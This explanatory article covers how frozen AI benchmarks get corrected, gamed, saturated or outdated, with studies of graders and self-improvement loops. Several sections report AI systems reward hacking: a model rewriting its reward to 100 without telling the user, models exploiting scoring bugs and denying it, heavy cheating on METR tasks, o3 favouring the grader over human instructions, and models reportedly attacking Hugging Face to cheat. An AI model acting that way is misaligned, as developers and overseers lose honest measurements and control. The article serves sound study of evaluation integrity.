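# Who updates a fixed AI evaluation when the task it measures keeps changing

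## What is a frozen evaluation standard, and which parts of it can change?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which combine a set of questions or tasks, a method of marking the answers, and a score that can be compared across systems. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and regulators have begun to ask for them. The people who run a benchmark usually try to keep it fixed so that nobody can change it to get a result they want, and so that scores from different years stay comparable. But the tasks, dangers and needs behind the test keep changing, and sometimes the test was wrong from the start, so somebody has to decide whether to change it.

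Humanity's Last Exam shows how awkward that decision can be. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built this benchmark from very hard academic questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, and fixed the list at 2,500 questions in April 2025. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have public scores on it. The owners' paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports 8.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 25.3% for its later GPT-5. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit listed on its *Research* page as "About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong". The owners ran their own check on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer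 was enough to count. They put the rate for the whole public exam at 15.4%.

The owners could correct the wrong answers, but then old and new scores would no longer come from the same test. Leaving the answers alone would mean that a model lost the point for giving the true answer. They could also rerun every old model on a corrected exam, but that costs money, and companies withdraw old models. They left the original unchanged and started a second copy that does change, HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page has a version of it dated 17 September 2026.

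Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not wait for it. For *HLE-Verified*, they reviewed all 2,500 questions, keeping 668 unchanged, repairing 1,143 and labelling the remaining 689 uncertain. The same eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

### The four parts

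An evaluation standard has four parts. The *items* are the questions or tasks. The *grader*, which can be an answer key, a program, a person or another AI model, determines whether an answer is good. The *combining rule* turns the marks on individual items into one result. The *threshold* is the score or finding at which a decision changes, such as whether a company may release a model.

Changing any one part of the standard can change the verdict, as this invented example shows. A school will license an AI tutor only if it scores at least 75% on a ten-question test, with eight questions in mathematics and two in chemistry. The tutor answers five mathematics questions and both chemistry questions correctly. Its ten answers stay the same in every row below.

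| Part that changes | The change | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7 of 10 = 70% | No licence |
| Items | The school drops an ambiguous mathematics question that the tutor got wrong | 7 of 9 = 78% | Licence |
| Grader | A corrected answer key accepts one more of the tutor's mathematics answers | 8 of 10 = 80% | Licence |
| Combining rule | Each subject counts for half: the average of 5/8 and 2/2 | 81% | Licence |
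| Threshold | The school asks for 70% | 7 of 10 = 70% | Licence |

All four changes help the tutor here, but they could as easily have hurt it. If the school had dropped a question that the tutor got right, the score would have fallen to 67%. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer would instead prefer a low score if its safety framework (its published rules on such capabilities) requires stronger protections above a certain score.

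Graders often have more than one part. On Humanity's Last Exam, o3-mini, an OpenAI model, judges whether a system's response matches the answer key. The owners instruct o3-mini not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer, so an error in the key carries over into the scores. Scale Labs also warns that another judge model could produce slightly different scores in borderline cases, such as how much rounding to accept.

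Image recognition shows most clearly how much a grader can matter. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a re-grading of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that earlier models tended to get wrong. Accepting corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. A stricter rule accepted only labels for things actually in the picture. It turned 26% of the original errors into successes, but it also turned 13% of the original successes into errors, because the old labels had given credit for objects that were not there. The order of the models changed much less than their scores did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order). An error in the answer key may therefore hardly matter for comparing models, but matter a great deal for deciding whether a model passes a threshold such as 65%.

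Changing a benchmark's questions can also change how models rank. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without flawed questions. Removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing questions at random did.

The combining rule gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like arithmetic. Scale's leaderboard ranks a model by counting how many others beat it by more than the margin of error. Under that rule, the five models with scores between 44.32% and 46.50% all tie for second place, behind a leader at 54.80%. Plain accuracy would put them second to sixth. Similar choices can be hidden behind a benchmark's name. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 "on MATH" to one outside firm's reported result on the advanced mathematics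 subset of a 500-question version. The threshold is the easiest part to change, because nobody has to write new questions or run a model again.

### Why people change a test

The simplest reason is that someone has found errors. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and in 6.49% of questions overall. Such errors spread because benchmark makers often build on older benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels that later tests inherited unchanged. The way people build hard tests also makes errors more likely. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key passes that screen easily because a model that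 answers it correctly is marked wrong. Reviewers did not have to verify each solution in full.

Test items or their answers also leak into models' training data, a problem called *contamination*. A high score may then reflect memorization. The usual remedy is to replace the leaked items.

Systems can also improve until a test no longer reliably tells the best ones apart, which is called *saturation*. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, and *Humanity's Last Exam* gives this as the reason for building a harder test. Scores near the maximum are the familiar cause, but a test with few tasks can fail to separate the best systems from the day it is released. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found more than one model in the leading group on 12 of 14 benchmarks. On Tau2 Airline, which has only 50 tasks, five of seven models were in that group.

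New threats and new user needs are harder to see in the scores. If attackers find a method that a safety test doesn't cover, models can keep passing the test while the danger grows. San Joaquin and colleagues give an example of changing user needs. The "needle in a haystack" test requires a model to find one planted fact in a long text, but many real applications require finding several facts and reasoning over them. The meaning of what a test measures can also change over time, which is called *concept drift*. For example, a test of harmful content depends on what its writers considered harmful at the time. If views of harm later change, an audit of the answer key may find nothing, because nobody made a mistake.

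Finally, somebody may want a different result, and can present this motive as any of the other reasons. Suppose a company checks a benchmark for errors only in the questions its own model got wrong. Every error it finds may be real and every correction right, but the new score will still overstate the model's performance, because nobody looked for questions where its answer matched an incorrect key. The two re-markings of ImageNet-Hard show how much room there is for this kind of bias, since the lenient rule could only add points, while the strict rule also took some away. A company can also cite contamination to remove items on which a rival did well, or cite user needs to give more weight to its own best subject. A developer that dislikes its result on a danger test can say, perhaps correctly, that the test no longer reflects realistic threats.

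People may also leave a test unchanged because they want a particular result. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that AI companies have little incentive to retire a benchmark on which they look good, and that benchmark makers may resist retirement to protect their earlier work and their reputations. Preserving comparability is a legitimate reason to keep a test fixed, but people with these motives can cite it too, so outsiders learn little from the stated reason. It is more useful to know who made the decision and whether they had already seen how it would affect the scores.

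### Who has a hand in it

Five parties matter. The *owner* can issue a new version of the standard. The *evaluated developer* made the system under test. An *independent evaluator* runs the test and has no stake in the outcome. The *user of the score* relies on it to make decisions, such as which product to buy or which research direction to choose. A *regulator* can attach legal consequences to the score. San Joaquin and colleagues also propose letting public authorities declare a benchmark unfit for use when its owner will not or cannot do so.

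One organisation can hold several of these roles. *HLE-Verified* comes from researchers at Alibaba, some of them in the team that makes the Qwen models, so a model developer rewrote an exam that the industry uses to compare models. The published method gives no sign that the researchers favoured anyone. They brought in outside experts, had two teams propose repairs independently, and documented what they could not settle, but their internal reviewers had the final say. OpenAI makes several of the models tested on the original exam, as well as the model that graded their answers. It also funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI, the benchmark's owner, discloses in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

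Overlaps like these would worry people less if someone else routinely repeated the tests, but that rarely happens. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

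### Goodhart's law, and two meanings of "frozen"

The best-known argument about fixed measures comes from economics. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by measures of the money supply that had until then moved in step with national income and inflation. Within a few years many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this in 1975 at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, whose bibliography lists his paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, which says that a pattern observed in the figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the version in *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist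 Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

For AI tests, the obvious route is *gaming*, which means raising a score without improving at the task it stands for. San Joaquin and colleagues point to Llama 4, which Meta tuned specifically for conversational benchmarks. But the law also applies when nobody cheats. If many developers enter a test and the highest score wins, the winning score partly reflects luck. *SOTA or Luck?* corrected for this on Tau2 Airline, and the leader's score fell by 3.07 points.

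Goodhart's law is sometimes cited as a reason to keep changing tests and sometimes as a reason to lock them, and the word "frozen" can describe both kinds of test. It can mean that nobody may change the standard during a stated period, or that the party under evaluation may never change it, although somebody else may. The original Humanity's Last Exam is frozen for everyone, which keeps its scores comparable but leaves its errors uncorrected. HLE-Rolling changes, but its owners decide how, not the companies whose models it tests. If a company writes a test for its own models and leaves it unchanged for years only because it likes the results, nothing prevents the company from changing it later.

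Because the questions of Humanity's Last Exam are public, Alibaba could publish a revised copy without any power over the original. A score therefore means little without its *version*, the numbered and archived state of the standard it belongs to. People who use scores help decide which version counts by choosing which one to quote. Neither kind of freezing stops a developer from training on public questions. For this reason, the exam's owners list models released after its publication separately and keep a private set of questions to check whether models have merely learned the public ones. Scale's leaderboard does not report scores on that private set.

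## Why keep the grader fixed?

Developers now let AI agents improve other AI systems, using a grader to decide which changes to keep. The case for a fixed grader is strongest here, for three reasons. A system that can edit its own grader may do that instead of improving. A developer who can change the goal after seeing the results will be tempted to do so. And if the grader changes, nobody can tell how much the system has improved.

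### A loop with a fixed grader

*autoresearch*, which the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is a small and much-imitated example. The project has three main files. An AI agent works overnight on the code that trains a small language model, running one experiment after another with nobody watching.

| File | What it contains | Who edits it |
|---|---|---|
| prepare.py | Data preparation, fixed constants and the evaluation code | Nobody |
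| train.py | The model and the code that trains it | The agent |
| program.md | Instructions for the agent | The human |

In each round the agent changes train.py, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score beats the best so far and otherwise goes back to the previous version. Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred a night.

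The score is *validation bits per byte*, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. A lower number means better prediction. Counting by byte matters because language models cut text into chunks called tokens, and the agent may change how large these are. Suppose one model needs 2.4 bits per token with three-byte tokens, and another needs 3.0 bits per token with four-byte tokens. The second model predicts better, at 0.75 bits per byte against 0.80, even though it needs more bits per token.

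The time limit is also part of the grader. Every model trains for the same five minutes, whatever its size, so runs on the same machine are comparable. A faster chip gets through more training in that time, so runs on different machines are not comparable.

Karpathy's tips for people with small computers show why the agent may not edit prepare.py, which contains the grader. He suggests switching to very simple stories, on which small models do well, and computing the score on much less text. The grader's owner can reasonably make both changes and start a new series of scores. If the agent made them halfway through the night, the score would improve without the model getting better.

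This arrangement produces real gains. According to O'Reilly, Karpathy's own run made 700 experiments in 48 hours and found 20 genuine improvements, which together sped up already optimised code by 11%. But only an instruction ("do not modify") keeps prepare.py fixed, and Karpathy's description mentions no technical lock. In the O'Reilly writer's own run, a code-tidying tool on the rented machine kept changing a setting in train.py after the agent had saved the file and before the experiment ran. The agent didn't notice because it compared saved versions, not the file that ran, and the writer lost about four hours of computing. The writer now plans to check the file before every experiment, and the same check would protect prepare.py.

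### How often models game their graders

Researchers usually call it *reward hacking* when an AI system games its grader. The clearest case is a model that rewrites the grader itself. In 2024 Anthropic trained models in a series of environments that allowed increasingly serious cheating, to see whether they would go on to tamper with their own reward. In one published example, a model changed its reward to always be a perfect 100 and did not tell the user.

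Most measurements cover a wider range of behaviour, such as exploiting a weak test or finding the answers. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code. METR found that the models could identify this behaviour as unwanted by users and disavowed it when asked. Instructions made little difference in METR's comparison of prompts, which Rogero reproduces in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original prompt and with a request not to cheat. It was 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, and no wording brought it below 70%. This is a good reason to put the grader out of the model's reach instead of asking the model to leave it alone.

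The cheating rates reported in 2026 vary widely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Kunvar Thaman gave models tasks that required tools and found exploit rates from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rogero reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a programming test. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs. The reviewing model attributed 63% of the successful repairs to looking up a known solution. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks all cheated, and most would not admit it.

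The newest comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 20 models. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

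These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Gray Swan also counts an agent that oversteps its permissions, for example by deleting a file another team was using, while Cursor's figure covers only successful runs. It is also unclear whether better models cheat more. Rogero lists two studies in which they generally did, each with one model family as an exception, and a third in which they cheated less.

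So "will edit its grader" is too strong for some current models. But even a low rate of cheating matters in a long search. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of experiments, independently each time, it would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of cheating at least once in a hundred. The loop is also likely to keep that experiment, since cheating produces a good score. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes the related point that later versions inherit such changes, so the damage can build up.

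Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured the grader over conflicting human instructions as training went on. Locking one file also does not protect answers stored elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

### Moving the goal after the result

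People can spoil a test without changing any code if they choose the scoring rule late. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on that choice. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR uses the results to estimate a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts with detected cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

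METR normally counts cheating as failure, and it did not regard the result as a robust measure of the model's abilities. But a company could promise stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, then choose the rule after seeing both numbers. Without falsifying any runs, it could avoid the safeguards by counting the cheating as failure, then count it as success in its advertising.

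Choosing the test after seeing the results can also make luck look like progress. Suppose a useless change has a 5% chance of passing any given test. A developer who runs five independent tests and then picks which one counts will find at least one pass 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If the five tests were different ways of scoring the same runs, their results would be correlated, so the chance would be lower than 23% but still above 5%.

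The obvious remedy is to freeze both the candidate and the acceptance rule before the final evaluation, as *SoL-Pi* (2026) does in its search for cheaper ways to run AI agents. The agent doing the optimising has no control over the metrics or the tolerances. A candidate that fails is rejected without further tuning, because repeated attempts would gradually make the final test part of the search.

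This argument supports freezing a rule only from before the results arrive until after the decision, with any correction made openly and applied to the next version. Banning all late changes would protect mistakes as well as honest results, because some errors come to light only when results arrive. *RIDAR* (2026), a system for catching integrity problems in AI research agents, has a checklist that distinguishes fixing a demonstrated error from moving the criterion after a bad result in a way that favours the outcome. The checklist also covers whether the record was updated truthfully or rewritten as if the new design had been there from the start.

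### Telling whether the system got better

A score that rises from 60 to 70 might reflect a better system or an easier test. If both the system and the test changed, we cannot tell from the two scores alone which one caused the rise. This ambiguity matters most for claims that an AI system keeps improving itself over many rounds.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. They distinguish the *development signal*, which guides the choice of changes inside the loop, from an *audit*, which checks the result with tasks that weren't used to make those choices. They argue that to show gains accumulate, researchers must use the same fixed set of tasks to audit every round they keep, because the development signal isn't enough. In one study they cite, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy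 on a hidden answer key stayed flat. In a robotics study, changes repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

Of the 90 studies that called their systems recursively self-improving, only 60% reported results on tasks they had not used for selection. In a smaller sample coded by hand, the share was 45%. Chen and colleagues also want the audit's grader not to share the development judge's systematic errors, because new tasks help little if the same kind of judge grades them with the same bias. By this standard, autoresearch has a good development signal but no audit, because it uses a single validation score both to select changes and to report progress.

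### What no automated gate can guarantee

Even a perfectly protected grader would have limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves one for any *gate*, meaning a program that accepts or rejects proposed new versions of a system. No automated gate that always reaches a decision can accept every possible improvement and reject every other change.

The proof uses a deliberately simple idea of quality. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The current program, *p*, scores 0. The proposed replacement, *q*, works like this:

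1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q* itself.
2. If the gate accepts, *q* outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, *q* outputs 1.

V(*p*, *q*) is 1 if the gate accepts *q* and 0 if it rejects it, and *q* outputs 1 − V(*p*, *q*). If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and the gate has let through a non-improvement. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, even though it must refer to its own complete code.

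The proof depends on several assumptions. The gate must always stop, or *q* could wait for ever. The candidate must be able to run the gate, with no time limit. Quality must depend on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and both better and worse behaviour must be possible. The guarantee must also cover every candidate, including perverse ones nobody would propose in practice. Many useful gates are still possible, but none can offer this guarantee for every candidate.

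Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for a gate that judges single candidates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any general procedure for deciding how programs behave. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and they prove that no gate can do even the easier job of finding one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. Randomizing the gate's decisions doesn't avoid these limits, even if the gate may err up to a third of the time. Keeping its code secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and a system can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. A gate that changes over time has a candidate that defeats it in each of its states.

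The theorem is therefore better read as a reason to restrict the candidates or bring in an outside judge. It gives no reason to prefer a fixed gate to a changing one. The proof does not cover a gate that consults a person. Consulting a person is an old idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules and relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and weed out bad rules.

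Time limits also avoid the impossibility. If the gate runs a finite number of candidates for at most T steps each, it can find an improvement whenever there is one and never accept a false one. The trick with *q* fails because the gate takes more than T steps, so a candidate that has to run the gate first cannot finish in time. But "improvement" now means a better score within the time limit, which is not quite the intended meaning.

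### A fixed grader keeps its flaws

Moser and colleagues show that a system's score can rise while the number of tasks it gets right falls. In an example with ten tasks, a gate gives credit only for right answers within the time limit. Each new version gets one more task right within the limit but fails others that the previous version got right too slowly to earn credit.

| Version | Right in time (the gate's score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | True score |
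|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update, yet the system ends up half as good, even though nobody cheated or changed the grader. Rerunning the test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend doing this occasionally.

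Autoresearch has the same kind of time limit. In the run described for O'Reilly, the agent kept nine of its 40 experiments and improved the validation loss by 5.9%. Its biggest gain came from halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment), because this fitted more adjustments into five minutes. It also removed one of the model's eight layers. These are good choices for a five-minute run but may be poor ones for a model that trains for a month, and the five-minute score doesn't measure how they affect longer training.

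An outright error in the grader is worse, because the loop will keep optimising for the wrong thing. *AlphaLab* (2026), which describes an automated research system, warns that such errors "compound silently" as the system records false lessons and builds on them. In AlphaLab, one AI agent therefore writes the evaluation code, a second reviews it without seeing the first one's context, and a third runs tests. *AlphaLab* reports that this process settled all the substantive problems within five to ten rounds. These checks are sensible before freezing a grader, though agents built on similar models may overlook the same mistakes.

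Apart from saturation, reuse can make even a correct grader less reliable. A test is a limited sample of tasks, and a loop that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep changes that happened to suit those tasks. Chen and colleagues cite experiments on self-improving systems in which up to 20.7% of accepted changes were false promotions under existing evaluation methods. A method designed to account for reuse reduced this to zero while keeping the evaluator fixed. Other developers replace the grader on a schedule. The decline in reliability can also be slow. Studies of ImageNet and the competition site Kaggle, where people had reused the same test data for years, found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

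## How does a fixed test stop measuring what it was built to measure?

A fixed test can lose its value not only through overuse but also through saturation, concept drift, changing user needs, or a grader that isn't good enough to mark the latest models. Because the questions stay the same, the problem may not show in the scores alone.

### Saturation

Saturation is the best measured of these problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, most of them in wide use, and found high or very high saturation in 29. The study started from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Twenty-three researchers then recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

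Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest that seems achievable. If the top models bunch together at a lower level, the benchmark has merely *stagnated*, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the error to expect in that gap. For just two models, with scores s₁ and s₂ written as fractions, the calculation is:

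- error = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₂(1 − s₂)/m )
- index = exp( −(gap ÷ error)² )

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation, and values of 0.9 or more as very high. Ordinarily, m would be the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues use its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. A hypothetical test with 400 questions therefore counts as if it had 20. By the usual 95% standard, the gap is within error if it is smaller than 1.96 times the error.

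| Scores of the two models | Gap | Margin with all 400 questions | Margin with m = 20 | Index (m = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 94% | 1 point | 3.2 points | 14.1 points | 0.98 (very high) |
| 95% and 90% | 5 points | 3.6 points | 16.3 points | 0.695 (moderate) |
| 95% and 70% | 25 points | 5.0 points | 22.2 points | 0.008 (very low) |

The one-point gap is within error and the 25-point gap is outside it, whether m is 400 or 20. The five-point gap is outside the error with all 400 questions, but within it when m = 20.

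The same thing happens with real benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The index is 0.92, and the one-point gap is within the margin of error even if all 500 questions count. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five models were 11.4 points apart, and the index is 0.22, which is in the low category. That gap is still smaller than the discounted margin of error of about 18 points, although the margin would be under three points if all 2,500 questions counted. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one model beats another.

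The June 2026 version of the paper keeps the main findings of the February version and adds a check of how much they depend on settings such as the number of questions. Using the full number of questions left the benchmarks in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category out of five, so "nearly half are saturated" is a rough figure.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because its ceiling is the best score so far. LiveBench, whose owners regularly renew its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation.

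Older benchmarks were more saturated on average, which Akhtar and colleagues attribute to years of developers optimising against the same target. The trend with age was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the two most consistent predictors when they analysed the benchmarks' properties together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since the same scores on a larger test give a smaller error and so a lower index. Popularity made no clear difference once they had allowed for age.

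Benchmarks written by experts held up better. But they were also newer, which may explain some of the advantage.

Akhtar and colleagues found, surprisingly, that keeping the test data private did not slow saturation. They suggest that developers learn what kind of questions a hidden test contains and improve on those. But their sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, which is far too few to rule out a benefit. Private questions also guard against memorisation, so a high score on them is better evidence of real ability, even if every leading model gets one. If the test is good, saturation may just mean that models can now do the task.

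### Graders that can't keep up

Scores can also bunch together because the grader makes mistakes. Omni-MATH is a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, and its makers trained a small model, Omni-Judge, to decide whether an answer matches the answer key. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge*, had a mathematician review every problem. The mathematician edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for this kind of marking, for example because they needed a missing picture or asked for a proof. Ballon and colleagues published the result as Omni-MATH-2.

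On the 4,181 clean problems, they had both Omni-Judge and a newer model, GPT-5 mini, mark the same answers from five models.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro moved from third place to first when a different judge graded the same answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers to find out which judge was right. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where neither the problem nor the answer key was faulty.

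That figure does not mean that Omni-Judge marked nearly everything wrongly, since the judges disagreed on only about 8% of GPT-5's answers. The disagreements went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so GPT-5's score changed by only one point. Hundreds of answers can therefore be marked wrongly with little effect on the score.

Many of the mistakes were basic. In one problem about the height of a cone, the answer key had 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6. These are the same number, but Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer wrong.

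The judges' scores for Gemini 3 Pro differed by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12 points on the hardest, so a weak judge matters more as the work gets harder. The paper's title suggests that the models outgrew this judge, but Ballon and colleagues tested no older models. A judge that can't add fractions was probably making mistakes from the start, though they may have mattered less when most answers were plainly wrong.

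A better judge would not fix faults in the test itself. Another problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2 (85 ÷ 17 = 5). GPT-5 found the complete solution, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to trust the key. On problems with missing pictures, GPT-5 correctly replied 28 times that it lacked the necessary information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Scores on a test like this will level off below 100%, however good the models become.

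Graders of practical tasks have similar problems. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". The score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed such problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup, so better grading explains only part of the rise. In a flight-booking test, the same model found a loophole in the airline's policy that the test's designers had not thought of. The loophole got the customer a better result, but the grader failed the model.

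### When meanings change

Hate speech is a good example of concept drift because its vocabulary changes quickly. "Gammon" used to mean only ham, but in British politics it became an insult. A test written before then can't show whether a model recognises the insult.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models. One of its two tests had the models classify Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and scored each year separately. Most models did worse at detecting hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o, the best overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on the F1 score, which rewards catching hateful posts and penalises false alarms (1 is perfect).

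Part of that fall probably comes from a drop in the share of hateful posts in the sample, rather than from changes in language. FLAN-T5-small, a weak model in the study, appears to have labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the share fell from about half in 2017 to about 30% in 2022. When hateful posts become rarer, false alarms make up more of what a model flags, so its F1 score falls even if it recognises hate as well as before. By a rough calculation, this alone would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.76 to about 0.63.

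The other experiment avoids this problem. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced a word in each with a newly coined term with the same meaning. The verdict should have stayed the same, but six of the 20 models changed theirs more than 10% of the time. GPT-4o did so 9.4% of the time.

The study then compared how models ranked on four established hate-speech benchmarks with how they ranked on tests of changing language. The rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19. Most were negative, but all of the 90% confidence intervals included zero, so the study doesn't show that high scorers on the old tests do better or worse on newer language. The old benchmarks agreed with each other somewhat more, with an average correlation of 0.36, so checking one old test against another could give false reassurance.

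These were mostly small or older models, and current ones may handle new words better. Even if they do, someone would still have to decide what counts as hateful now before the test's owner could write a new answer key.

### From single answers to agents

Most tests of earlier language models consisted of a question, an answer and a mark. Many people now use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps, using tools and changing files. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so a small difference between models on single questions can become a large one over a whole task. Two models that get 99% and 98% of steps right would look almost equal on a test of single steps, but if every step has to be right and errors are independent, the first will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time and the second only 13%.

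Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code review software. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests had the model write code in one go and didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built a new test for agents, which showed the progress more clearly. Anthropic sells the model, so it had a commercial reason to prefer the new test. But Qodo is a customer with no obvious interest in making the model look good, and longer tasks are closer to what Qodo's users need.

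Public rankings have changed in the same way. On 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, announced a version of its Intelligence Index with "a shift toward agentic workloads". The company upgraded three tests, removed another and gave agent tasks more weight. On 4 September, it added a test of office-style work by agents and removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because that test was saturated.

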